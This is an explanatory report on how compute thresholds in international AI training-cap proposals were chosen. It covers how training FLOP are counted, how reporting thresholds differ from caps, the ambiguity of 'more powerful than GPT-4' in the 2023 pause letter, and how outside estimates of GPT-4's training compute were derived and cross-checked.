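# How the FLOP thresholds in international AI training-cap proposals were chosen

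## What does a FLOP threshold count?

A compute threshold is the amount of arithmetic a developer can use to train an AI model before some rule applies. Since 2023, campaigners and researchers have drafted international agreements that would forbid any training run above such a threshold, with proposed limits ranging from 10^23 operations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) to 10^27. Governments have also used thresholds for milder purposes. The United States set one at 10^26 in an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, and the European Union set one at 10^25 in its AI Act of 2024. These figures do not all measure the same thing, and a change of counting rule can move a model's total by as much as the gap between two proposals.

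### Totals and speeds

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training a model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so the total number of FLOP measures how much work the training took. This total is called the model's training compute, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP refers to it. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a chip or a cluster of chips works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

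Press reports have confused the total number of operations with the number per second. An Associated Press explainer from September 2024, which ABC News ran as *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, gave the US threshold as "10 to the 26th floating-point operations per second", or 100 septillion calculations each second. An NVIDIA H100, a standard training chip, does about 10^15 operations per second, so a machine that fast would need a hundred billion of them. A law firm's Mondaq note, *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, made the same mistake about the European rules.

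The abbreviation "FLOPs" is easy to misread because the "s" can stand for a plural or for "per second". One reader of the LessWrong post *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead* quoted a chat message whose writer put the human brain at 10^16 "flops" and the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at 10^23 "flops". The writer concluded that GPT-3 had used ten million times more computation than a brain. But the brain figure is operations per second, while the GPT-3 figure is total operations, so dividing the second by the first gives ten million seconds, or roughly 100 days of one brain's activity.

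Some proposals do limit FLOP per second, so the unit is worth checking each time. In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, proposes limits of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP/s for running it.

### Adding up a training run

The simplest way to calculate a training run's total FLOP is to multiply four quantities. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models give the formula as C = N · L · H · U, where N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is the average share of that peak the chips achieve.

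Take 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, running at 40% of peak for ten million seconds, which is a little under four months:

10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 10^7 = 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

This run would exceed the European threshold but stay below the American one. The same cluster would reach 10^23 FLOP in about seven hours, 10^24 in three days, 10^25 in a month, 10^26 in nine and a half months and 10^27 in almost eight years.

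U, the share of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves, is hard to estimate. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so no large run reaches the speed on the datasheet. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, suggests assuming 30% for large language models. Among the examples it cites, training achieved 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Epoch AI's later documentation puts the usual range for large runs at 30–50%. An outsider who knows the chips and the dates exactly, but assumes 30% when the true figure is 50%, will underestimate the compute by 40%.

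A developer can calculate the FLOP from the model's design instead of from the chips. A language model reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words). Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model), and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with P parameters on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6 · P · D operations. The Commission's example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Its other examples, which have between 600 million and 2.6 billion parameters, take between 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^23. The lowest figure in the cap proposals, 10^23, is thus about the compute used to train a quite small model.

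### Why arithmetic stands in for capability

Drafters of these rules count training operations as a proxy for what a model can do, because training compute tracks capability better than anything else a regulator can easily measure. The evidence comes from scaling laws, which are empirical curves that relate training compute to a model's loss, the size of the errors in its predictions. Loss falls smoothly as developers use more compute, on more parameters and more data in the right proportion. Practical abilities also improve, but less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, though some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend the measure but call it a very crude proxy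 for risk, because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with harm. Critics doubt that it belongs in law at all.

For a rule about training, though, when the count is available matters as much as how accurate it is. A developer knows the approximate total before the run starts, because it has already chosen the number of parameters and the amount of data and has to budget for the chips. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation costs roughly $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming an optimistic rental price. The Commission asks for an estimate accurate to within 30%, partly because some providers must make theirs before training ends. Afterwards, the company that rented out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model or its data.

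Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, and tests can miss some of them afterward. A regulator who wants extra safety checks on strong models can work within these limits, because the checks can follow the tests. A treaty meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model cannot rely on such tests, because the developer already has the model by the time the results arrive. A ban on systems above a certain capability therefore needs a proxy that can be measured before training, and compute is the usual choice.

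### Reporting thresholds and compute caps

The same number of FLOPs can serve as a reporting threshold or a compute cap. A developer may train above a reporting threshold but must notify someone or take on extra duties, whereas training above a compute cap is forbidden.

Both government thresholds are reporting thresholds. Under the American order, a developer above 10^26 operations had to notify the government, describe how it protected the model's parameters from theft, and share its safety test results. Under the AI Act, a developer above 10^25 must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. Neither rule banned training. In the Associated Press piece, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz nonetheless spoke of limits on "how much math you're allowed to do" and asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of 10^26. Under the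 order, the developer could have trained that model but would have had to meet the reporting and testing requirements.

Cap proposals often combine a threshold for oversight with a higher one for prohibition, which makes them easy to misquote. Aguirre would have American companies register runs above 10^25 FLOP and would ban runs above 10^27, so quoting 10^25 as his cap understates it by a factor of a hundred. A draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, has a "Danger Threshold" at 10^21, above which developers must show that they follow safeguards, and a "Moratorium Threshold" at 10^24, above which states prohibit development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, proposes three thresholds. According to MIRI's 2026 summary of *An International Agreement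 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, runs above 10^22 FLOP require monitoring, further training of an existing model may not exceed 10^23, and no training may exceed 10^24. *Compute Thresholds*, by the programmer and mathematician who writes as davidad (2023), also separates oversight from prohibition but gives no numbers. Inspectors would oversee runs above a "Frontier" threshold, and runs above a "Horizon" threshold would be forbidden unless a supermajority of an expert board and every participating state agreed to an exception.

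Heim and Koessler argue that, other things equal, a stricter requirement calls for a higher threshold, so that it catches fewer models by mistake. Several caps do the opposite. They are stricter than reporting requirements, yet at 10^24 they are ten times below the European reporting threshold and a hundred times below the American one. Heim and Koessler have in mind a filter that picks out models for closer examination, and they say that compute alone should generally not determine which measures a developer must take. Under a cap, compute determines nearly everything. This changes which error is worse, because a cap set too high allows the model it is meant to prevent, whereas a filter set too low wastes some inspectors' time.

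### Whose arithmetic, and which

The four-factor formula does not specify which operations to count. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that no standard method existed, and the proposals differ in at least three ways.

A FLOP count depends partly on how it treats numerical precision. A chip can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and shorter formats are less exact but much faster to compute with. In Epoch AI's averages for hardware in 2021, chips ran nearly six times as many 16-bit operations per second as 32-bit ones. Miotti and Wasil define FLOP as 32-bit operations and give no rate for converting other formats, although large developers had mostly moved to 16 bits by then. *Measuring Training Compute* (2024), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends counting every operation the same whatever its precision, and the Commission adopted the same rule. *Article II* of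 the draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a 2025 book by MIRI's leaders, uses either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by splitting the work into more operations of lower precision. davidad instead proposes a "standard FLOP" with a weight for each format, from 0.7 for a 4-bit multiplication to 1.33 for a 64-bit one. He writes that the weights are negotiable but should rest on evidence, such as comparisons of how well models predict text when their training differs only in number format.

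The table shows what 10^24 multiplications come to under each rule. For *Article II* it assumes that one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones.

| Rule | 8-bit | 16-bit | 32-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miotti and Wasil | no conversion given | no conversion given | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Frontier Model Forum, European Commission | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| If Anyone Builds It | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
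| davidad | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |

Apart from the gap in the 2023 treaty, precision changes the total by at most a factor of two. The choice of which training stages to count can matter more. Developers first pre-train a model at length on general text. They then fine-tune it or train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and is adjusted according to its scores. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1%, and that the many companies that repeatedly fine-tune the same model would have to report each time. The 1% figure now looks outdated. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), written with staff of Google DeepMind, found that the compute developers used to train models to reason was growing about tenfold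 every three to five months and could soon exceed pre-training compute. The AI Act counts all stages together. MIRI sets a separate post-training limit of 10^23, ten times lower than its main limit, and developers who fine-tune a model do not add the original model's compute.

The largest differences depend on whether the count includes compute used for other models. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher and 10^24 to train a student. Under the Commission's guidelines, the teacher's training does not count towards the student's total, which stays near 10^24. If it did count, the total would be 1.01 × 10^26, and the student would exceed a cap of 10^26. The Commission does count the compute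 a model uses to generate non-public training text for another model, including samples the developer discards.

davidad and Aguirre both close the distillation gap by tracing a model's ancestry. davidad's rule covers every computation in the causal history of a run, including base models and any models that may have written some of the training data. It applies recursively. If a developer fine-tunes model X into Y and then Y into Z, the compute for X and Y counts against the limit for Z. Aguirre calls the equivalent object a "compute causal graph": all the computations whose results, if changed, could have changed the model's output. A developer who wants to leave out an earlier computation needs a clear reason to think it had no influence. For a distilled model he spells out that the total includes the larger model's training.

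davidad and Aguirre stop the tracing at different points. Under davidad's rule, a developer who starts from random numbers and from data that provably existed before September 2021 need not account for anything further back. He gives no reason for choosing that month. Aguirre cuts the graph wherever a person has made a significant change to the input. Likewise, if a developer trains several models and a person discards all but one, the discarded trials do not count. davidad's test is easier to check, since a timestamp can settle it, but it is stricter for anyone who uses recent data. Today's web contains a great deal of text that AI models wrote, and under his rule a developer who trained on it would have to count those models' training compute, even without ever having used the models. Aguirre's test would exclude the compute behind text that a person had substantially rewritten, but someone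 would have to judge what is substantial. The Commission avoids the question by exempting publicly accessible synthetic text, on the ground that providers may be unable to tell it from other text.

The choice of what to count also changes how strict a cap is. Aguirre's 10^27 FLOP is the highest of the proposed limits, but he counts compute broadly. If a developer spent 6 × 10^26 FLOP on a teacher model and 5 × 10^26 on its student, each model would be well under 10^27 by the Commission's count. Aguirre would add the teacher's compute to the student's, for a total of 1.1 × 10^27, which is over his limit.

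## What did "more powerful than GPT-4" mean in the 2023 pause letter?

The best-known call for a limit on AI training contained no FLOP figure. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its strongest language model, eight days earlier. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that covered all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree to a pause quickly. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures.

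The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not define "powerful" in the letter. Some passages concern what models can do, such as the claim that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", for which a footnote cites OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report. Others concern size. The title refers to "giant" experiments, and the signatories wanted labs to step back from a race to "ever-larger" models and asked for oversight of large pools of computing capacity.

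The letter also quotes OpenAI's statement on artificial general intelligence, which said that the most advanced developers might at some point need to accept a common limit on how fast their training compute grows. FLI replied that the point had come. But a limit on growth is a different policy from a pause at GPT-4's level. If developers had agreed to use no more than three times the compute of their own previous largest run, OpenAI could have immediately started training a model with three times GPT-4's compute. That model would presumably have been more powerful than GPT-4, so the letter's pause would have ruled it out. A newcomer would have had to work up to GPT-4's level over several runs under the growth limit, but could have trained a model at that level straight away under the pause.

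### From power to size to compute

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, nine days after the letter's date, described the request as a six-month pause on models "larger than GPT-4". For a language model, "larger" usually means having more parameters, which is not the same as being more capable or using more compute. By the formula C ≈ 6 · P · D, a model with half of GPT-4's parameters and four times its training text would take twice the compute to train.

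The same FAQ addresses the objection that nobody knows what "more powerful than GPT-4" means. FLI's staff wrote that most researchers considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold". They did not specify the threshold or explain why, and they did not commit to setting it at GPT-4's own compute, though that is the natural reading.

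It is unclear how much weight to give the FAQ's compute reading. FLI noted that the FAQ did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views and that it would keep updating the FAQ as questions came in. FLI staff had written the letter in consultation with outside experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories first saw the letter when FLI asked them to sign it. They endorsed a limit defined by capability relative to GPT-4, and FLI added the compute reading afterwards.

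The Future of Life Institute (FLI) put more emphasis on compute in its policy brief *Policymaking in the Pause*, published on 12 April 2023 and revised a week later. FLI now described the pause as covering the "riskiest and most resource-intensive" experiments. It recommended that governments make access to large amounts of AI computing power conditional on a comprehensive risk assessment that included a detailed plan for minimising harm. This is closer to a licence than to a compute cap or a reporting threshold, because a developer could use that much compute, but only after completing the assessment.

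FLI argued for controlling compute because governments can measure it more easily than talent, data or algorithms, and because the supply chain for advanced chips is highly centralised. Its brief therefore proposed that governments monitor data centres in their territory, that chip suppliers and cloud companies be required to check who their customers are, and that chips' built-in software be able to alert regulators to large unauthorised training runs. The brief did not specify how much compute counts as "large". It recommended that countries set up AI agencies based on a model by the economist Anton Korinek. Among other jobs, these agencies would define a threshold for oversight, such as a certain level of compute.

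### Ceilings without a figure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In a TIME essay published on 29 March, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also wanted a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, and would "move it downward over the coming years" to compensate for more efficient algorithms. He gave no starting level. There is little basis for deriving one from his view of the danger, since he held that nobody could calculate in advance what would happen when, and that a lab might cross a critical line without noticing, but he did not present this as his reason for omitting a figure.

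He wanted the ceiling to fall because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If they halved it every year, then after three years a ceiling fixed at GPT-4's compute would allow models that would have needed eight times as much compute in 2023. Governments would have to halve the ceiling every year to keep the permitted capability constant.

davidad's 2023 rules, which separate a Frontier threshold for inspection from a Horizon threshold for prohibition, would move both lines in both directions. They would rise slightly every calendar day on an explicit schedule. They would fall when someone discovered a way to get more out of the same compute, through a rapid formal process that required a vote by a neutral international board of experts. davidad proposed the daily rise to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities at the end of a pause. FLI's six months carried that risk,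 since developers could spend the time collecting chips and improving their methods, then start much bigger runs on the day it ended. He worked out how the thresholds should change in more detail than anyone else that year, but did not propose values for them to start from.

Conjecture, an AI safety company, recommended thresholds with the same two names to the British government's new AI taskforce. Its *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce*, dated 21 July 2023, defined both by the total FLOP of a training run. Runs at or above the Horizon Threshold would be prohibited by default. The government could lower both thresholds to account for algorithmic progress, or relax the prohibition if developers produced credible plans for predicting and controlling what their systems could do. The paper specified the consequences of crossing each threshold but gave no FLOP figure for either.

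By the autumn, several people who had signed the March letter, including Bengio, Gary Marcus, Bart Selman, Yi Zeng and Jaan Tallinn, were asking for a compute limit directly. They signed *Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter hosted at aitreaty.org, which mainly called for "internationally upheld thresholds" on the compute used to train any model, with a procedure to lower them as algorithms improved. Its organisers, led by the forecaster Tolga Bilge, announced it on 30 October 2023, two days before the first global summit on AI safety. "Thresholds" could mean either a cap or a trigger for oversight. The organisers' announcement on PR Newswire, *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), suggests a cap, since it describes them as limits on the computation "that can be used to train any given model". But in the same announcement, Bengio said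 that companies designing systems above some level of computational capability should have to be "demonstrably safe". That would let companies exceed the level if they met a safety condition, which a cap would not allow. The signatories had therefore not settled on the kind of limit or its height.

### Released models as the yardstick

The US government also used capability wording, but in voluntary commitments that did not stop companies from training models. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced these commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies' promises included having testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, protecting the models' parameters from theft and publishing reports on what the models could do. Ee and O'Brien, writing for the research organisation GovAI in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought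 it notable that the commitments explicitly targeted frontier models.

The commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) cover generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document gives the example of models more powerful than any already released, which then included GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, wrote in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments did not apply to new systems that only matched GPT-4, which he called the best general-purpose system of the day. He added that they also seemed to exclude narrower systems, however dangerous in their own field.

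The word "current" is also ambiguous, because the White House did not specify whether it meant July 2023 or the day of each release. The first reading fixes the threshold. Under the second, the threshold rises with every new model, so if two companies release equally strong systems a month apart, only the first has to test.

In September 2023, the White House changed the baseline for a second round of signatories. Its *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covered models more powerful than the most advanced model of "the company making the commitment". A company whose best model was well below GPT-4 therefore took on duties for its next modest improvement, while OpenAI, under the July text, could have released an identical model without them. This may be sensible for voluntary promises, since each company knows its own best model and every signatory has something in scope. As a limit on training,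 it would cap each developer at a different level.

### What capability wording gets right

The March letter expressed concern about what AI systems would be able to do. A compute threshold is an imperfect proxy for those capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that a compute threshold may miss smaller models with harmful capabilities and may overwhelm evaluators with large models that have only benign ones.

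Capability wording also avoids most of the bookkeeping that FLOP counts require. If a developer distils a large teacher model into a small student that outperforms GPT-4, the student exceeds the limit whether or not the teacher's compute is counted. Fine-tuning and number formats need no counting rules either. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to match GPT-4, but it does not loosen a limit set at GPT-4's abilities. Such a limit therefore does not need a procedure for lowering it, which Yudkowsky, davidad and the aitreaty.org organisers all had to add for their thresholds.

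A rough line may have been enough for a voluntary pause in the spring of 2023. FLI's staff wrote in the FAQ that the request concerned a very small pool of developers. The few labs near GPT-4's level would seldom have doubted which projects FLI meant, since a company planning a successor to its flagship model intends it to be better. FLI returned to capability wording in October 2025, when it asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The statement described its target as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", as quoted in BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. This benchmark is human ability instead of a particular product, but again there is no FLOP figure.

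### Applying the phrase to a training run

The wording is hard to apply when someone other than the developer must decide whether to allow a training run, because there is no finished model to test yet. As a partial remedy, Conjecture proposed testing the unfinished model at intervals and letting training continue only if it passed. It also wanted the government to commit to stopping runs that failed, because a developer barred only from releasing a model could still finish it and use it internally, or have it stolen. Under the FLI wording, the regulator would have to stop a run once the unfinished model became more powerful than GPT-4. But the model would not yet have had the fine-tuning that made GPT-4 useful, so it would tend to look weaker than it was. Conjecture also cautioned that testers find only the capabilities their prompts bring out.

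Even once a model is finished, judging whether it is "more powerful" requires a scale. Suppose GPT-4 scores 75 on a coding test and 75 on a law exam, and a new model scores 90 and 60. If the two tests count equally, the models tie. The new model was illegal to train if coding counts for slightly more, and legal if law does. The White House's "overall" requires such weights but doesn't give them, and its separate mention of DALL-E 2 shows that text and images need different scales. Companies have since written much more specific capability thresholds for their own safety policies, but according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), these differ so much between companies that outsiders still struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one.

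Regulators would also need to know which models to test. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that testing every model would ruin small companies and waste thousands of evaluations on models that foreseeably pose no risk. It also argues that the alternatives to compute, such as the number of users or the money spent, track performance even less well. Most of the 166 respondents to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) wanted several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but were divided over what role training compute should play.

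No lab had to interpret FLI's phrase, because none paused. Six months after the letter, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop companies from working towards more powerful models, and that executives were caught in a "race to the bottom". He blamed competition, so the episode is poor evidence that the vague wording prevented a pause. The vagueness did make the proposal hard to debate. During a forum debate on a pause that September, Davidmanheim (2023) objected in *What's in a Pause?* that it is not very meaningful to agree or disagree with a policy that has no details.

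Compute was the obvious way to make "more powerful than GPT-4" precise, as FLI's staff had suggested in the FAQ, and the campaign group PauseAI has since given the phrase a numerical definition. But OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 took, so a rival lab could add up its own operations but had no official total to compare them with. OpenAI, the only company that knew where the line lay, also had the most to lose from it. An enforceable version of the phrase therefore had to rely on an outsider's estimate, such as the one by Ben Cottier of Epoch AI that FLI had printed in its April brief.

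## How was GPT-4's training compute estimated, and how firm is the figure?

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 does not give the model's training compute. Citing competition and safety, the company wrote that the report contained "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute" and several other matters. *OpenAI*, a scorecard of the company's openness from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reproduces the sentence. Every figure for GPT-4's training compute therefore comes from outside the company. The generally used figure, about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is from Epoch AI.

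### Cottier's estimate of April 2023

Ben Cottier's early version of the estimate appeared in the April 2023 brief from the Future of Life Institute, four weeks after GPT-4's release. According to a chart caption in the brief, OpenAI used approximately 700% more compute on GPT-4 than Google used on Minerva, the next closest model, and 7,000% more than OpenAI used on GPT-3.

Percentages this large are easy to misread. An increase of 700% means 8 times as much, and an increase of 7,000% means 71 times as much. To turn these multiples into FLOP, one needs the compute of one of the older models. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) lists GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which gives

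71 × 3.1 × 10^23 = 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Since the caption's 7,000% is rounded, anything from about 2.0 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP would fit it. Epoch's current figure of 2.1 × 10^25 is 68 times GPT-3's training compute, so its estimate has hardly changed since April 2023.

The GPT-3 figure is fairly solid because OpenAI published enough about that model for outsiders to count the operations. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) calculated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the smaller versions of GPT-3 took 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP in total, or 14% of the main run. That implies about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP for the main run, close to the listed figure.

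Dividing GPT-4's compute by 8 gives 2.6 to 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Minerva. This estimate is derived from the caption, so it can't be used to confirm the caption.

GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch in November 2022, used about as much training compute as Minerva. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* lists it at 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, without an error range. That is 8.4 times the figure for GPT-3, and the figure for GPT-4 is 8.1 times that for GPT-3.5. If Cottier was right that no other model came closer to GPT-4 than Minerva, then in April 2023 a threshold anywhere between about 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have separated GPT-4 from every other known model. A regulator could therefore have singled out GPT-4 without knowing its compute very precisely.

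### The SemiAnalysis account

Three months later, on 10 July 2023, the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis published a much more detailed account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). Patel and Wong wrote that they had gathered information "from many sources" but named none. They kept the detailed figures for paying subscribers, but summaries soon spread them. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* gives a training set of about 13 trillion tokens and a training cost of around $63 million. *Everything We Know About GPT-4*, from the software vendor Klu, gives about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days, more than 1.8 trillion parameters, and a total of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP.

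The total can be checked against the hardware. Cottier and colleagues list the A100's peak speed as 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Taking the middle of the range, 95 days, the cluster's maximum output would have been

25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × 3.12 × 10^14 = 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. To get 2.15 × 10^25 from this, the chips must have averaged about 34% of their peak speed. That is plausible, since it falls inside the 30–50% that Epoch considers usual for large runs. But nobody outside OpenAI has measured it, and the rest of that range would do as well. With 90 days and 30%, the total is 1.8 × 10^25. With 100 days and 50%, it is 3.4 × 10^25.

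The hardware calculation also depends on the number format, which OpenAI did not disclose. 16 bits is the natural assumption for a large language model from 2022.

The other check uses the amount of training text and the formula C ≈ 6 · P · D, with one complication. In most earlier language models, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Patel and Wong describe GPT-4 as sparse, meaning that the model uses only some of its parameters on each token. The P in the formula then has to be the number of active parameters. Klu puts this at "several hundred billion" without being more exact. If that means 200 to 400 billion, then 13 trillion tokens would take between 1.6 and 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. To match 2.15 × 10^25 exactly, GPT-4 would need

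2.15 × 10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.3 × 10^13) = 276 billion active parameters,

or about 15% of the total.

The estimate depends heavily on sparsity. Putting all 1.8 trillion parameters into the formula gives 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put GPT-4 over the American reporting threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how the group fills in its database, says to count only the active parameters of sparse models.

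The chip figures and the text figures share no inputs but give about the same total, which is some evidence that the account is coherent. It is weaker evidence that the account is true, because the same anonymous sources supplied both sets of figures, and anyone who knew the formulas could have made them agree.

The $63 million cost adds nothing, because it is almost certainly the same chip-hours multiplied by a price. 25,000 chips running for 95 days comes to 57 million chip-hours, so the implied price is about $1.10 per hour. (In SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall*, from January 2023, the newsletter had used $1.50 for the same chip.)

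Patel and Wong also wrote that OpenAI had wanted to scale up 100 times over GPT-3. If they meant compute, the target would have been 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and OpenAI fell a little short of it.

### How many separate estimates are there?

The inputs behind Epoch's current figure for GPT-4's training compute look very similar to SemiAnalysis's, so the two estimates may not be independent. Writers have cited them as separate sources. *Report on Frontier Model Training*, for example, refers to GPT-4's compute "as estimated by Epoch and Semianalysis".

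Epoch AI describes its method for GPT-4 as an estimate from training hardware and training duration, and its guide adds that the information on both came from secondhand reporting. Several later papers show which values Epoch used:

- *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) takes 57,000,000 A100-hours for GPT-4 from Epoch's dataset. This is exactly 25,000 chips for 95 days, the midpoint of the range in Klu's summary.
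- Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. They price an A100 at $15,000, and their multipliers for servers and networking raise this to about $30,600 per chip. At that price, $800 million buys about 26,000 chips.
- Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, writing for Epoch, says that GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train.

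It seems fair to treat Epoch's current figure and the SemiAnalysis account as a single estimate. But Cottier published his figure in April 2023, three months before the SemiAnalysis article, so he cannot have copied it, and the two figures differ by only a few percent. This is the best reason to think that SemiAnalysis did not invent the number. Cottier may still have relied on the same industry talk about OpenAI's cluster that later reached SemiAnalysis, and SemiAnalysis's sources may have seen his figure.

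Other people's use of the figure doesn't make it any firmer. In *Tracking large-scale AI models* (2024), Rahman, Owen and You write that the open model Falcon-180B was trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a fifth of GPT-4's compute, but they work at Epoch and rely on Epoch's own estimate for GPT-4. A footnote in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a 2023 estimate by Steinhardt that uses 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, about half of Epoch's figure, though he may have rounded to the nearest power of ten.

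The AI company Inflection said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than the 1.0 × 10^25 that Inflection reported for the weaker Inflection-2. Epoch resolved the conflict by assuming that the newer model took at least 1.0 × 10^25. If that assumption and the 40% are both right, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10^25. But it is unclear how Inflection would have known GPT-4's compute, and if it used a public estimate, the argument is circular.

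Test scores offer a rougher check. Epoch can fit a curve of scores against compute for models whose compute is known, then use it to estimate the compute of a model whose developer hasn't disclosed it. This gives 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch says is known to be similar to GPT-4 in training compute. This suggests a figure near 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, though the method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

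Finally, OpenAI's budget limits how large the run could have been. *Report on Frontier Model Training* quotes a leaked projection that OpenAI would spend $416 million on computing and data in 2022. Cottier and colleagues, citing OpenAI's own report, say GPT-4's training ended in August of that year. At $1.10 to $1.50 per A100-hour and a third of peak speed, the full $416 million would have bought 1.0 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The run SemiAnalysis described would have used 15–20% of that. OpenAI may have paid Microsoft less than the market price, so the true limit could be higher, but a GPT-4 run of several times 10^26 FLOP is still hard to believe.

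### How large the error could be

Epoch gives its GPT-4 estimate two different confidence ratings, both low. Its guide lists GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" entry, for which the 90% confidence interval extends a factor of 31 in each direction. That interval would put GPT-4's compute between 6.8 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP labels the figure "Low-precision" and reserves "Speculative" for models Epoch knows even less about. Epoch also warns that some speculative entries rest on leaked sources or partial information about hardware.

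The factor of 31 is probably much too wide for GPT-4's compute. It applies to a whole class of entries and reflects whichever of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size is most uncertain. Both ends of the interval also seem implausible. At the low end, GPT-4 would have used about twice as much compute as GPT-3 and a quarter of the estimate for GPT-3.5. At the high end, 25,000 A100s would have needed more than two and a half years at full speed, but Nvidia released the A100 in May 2020, only 27 months before training ended.

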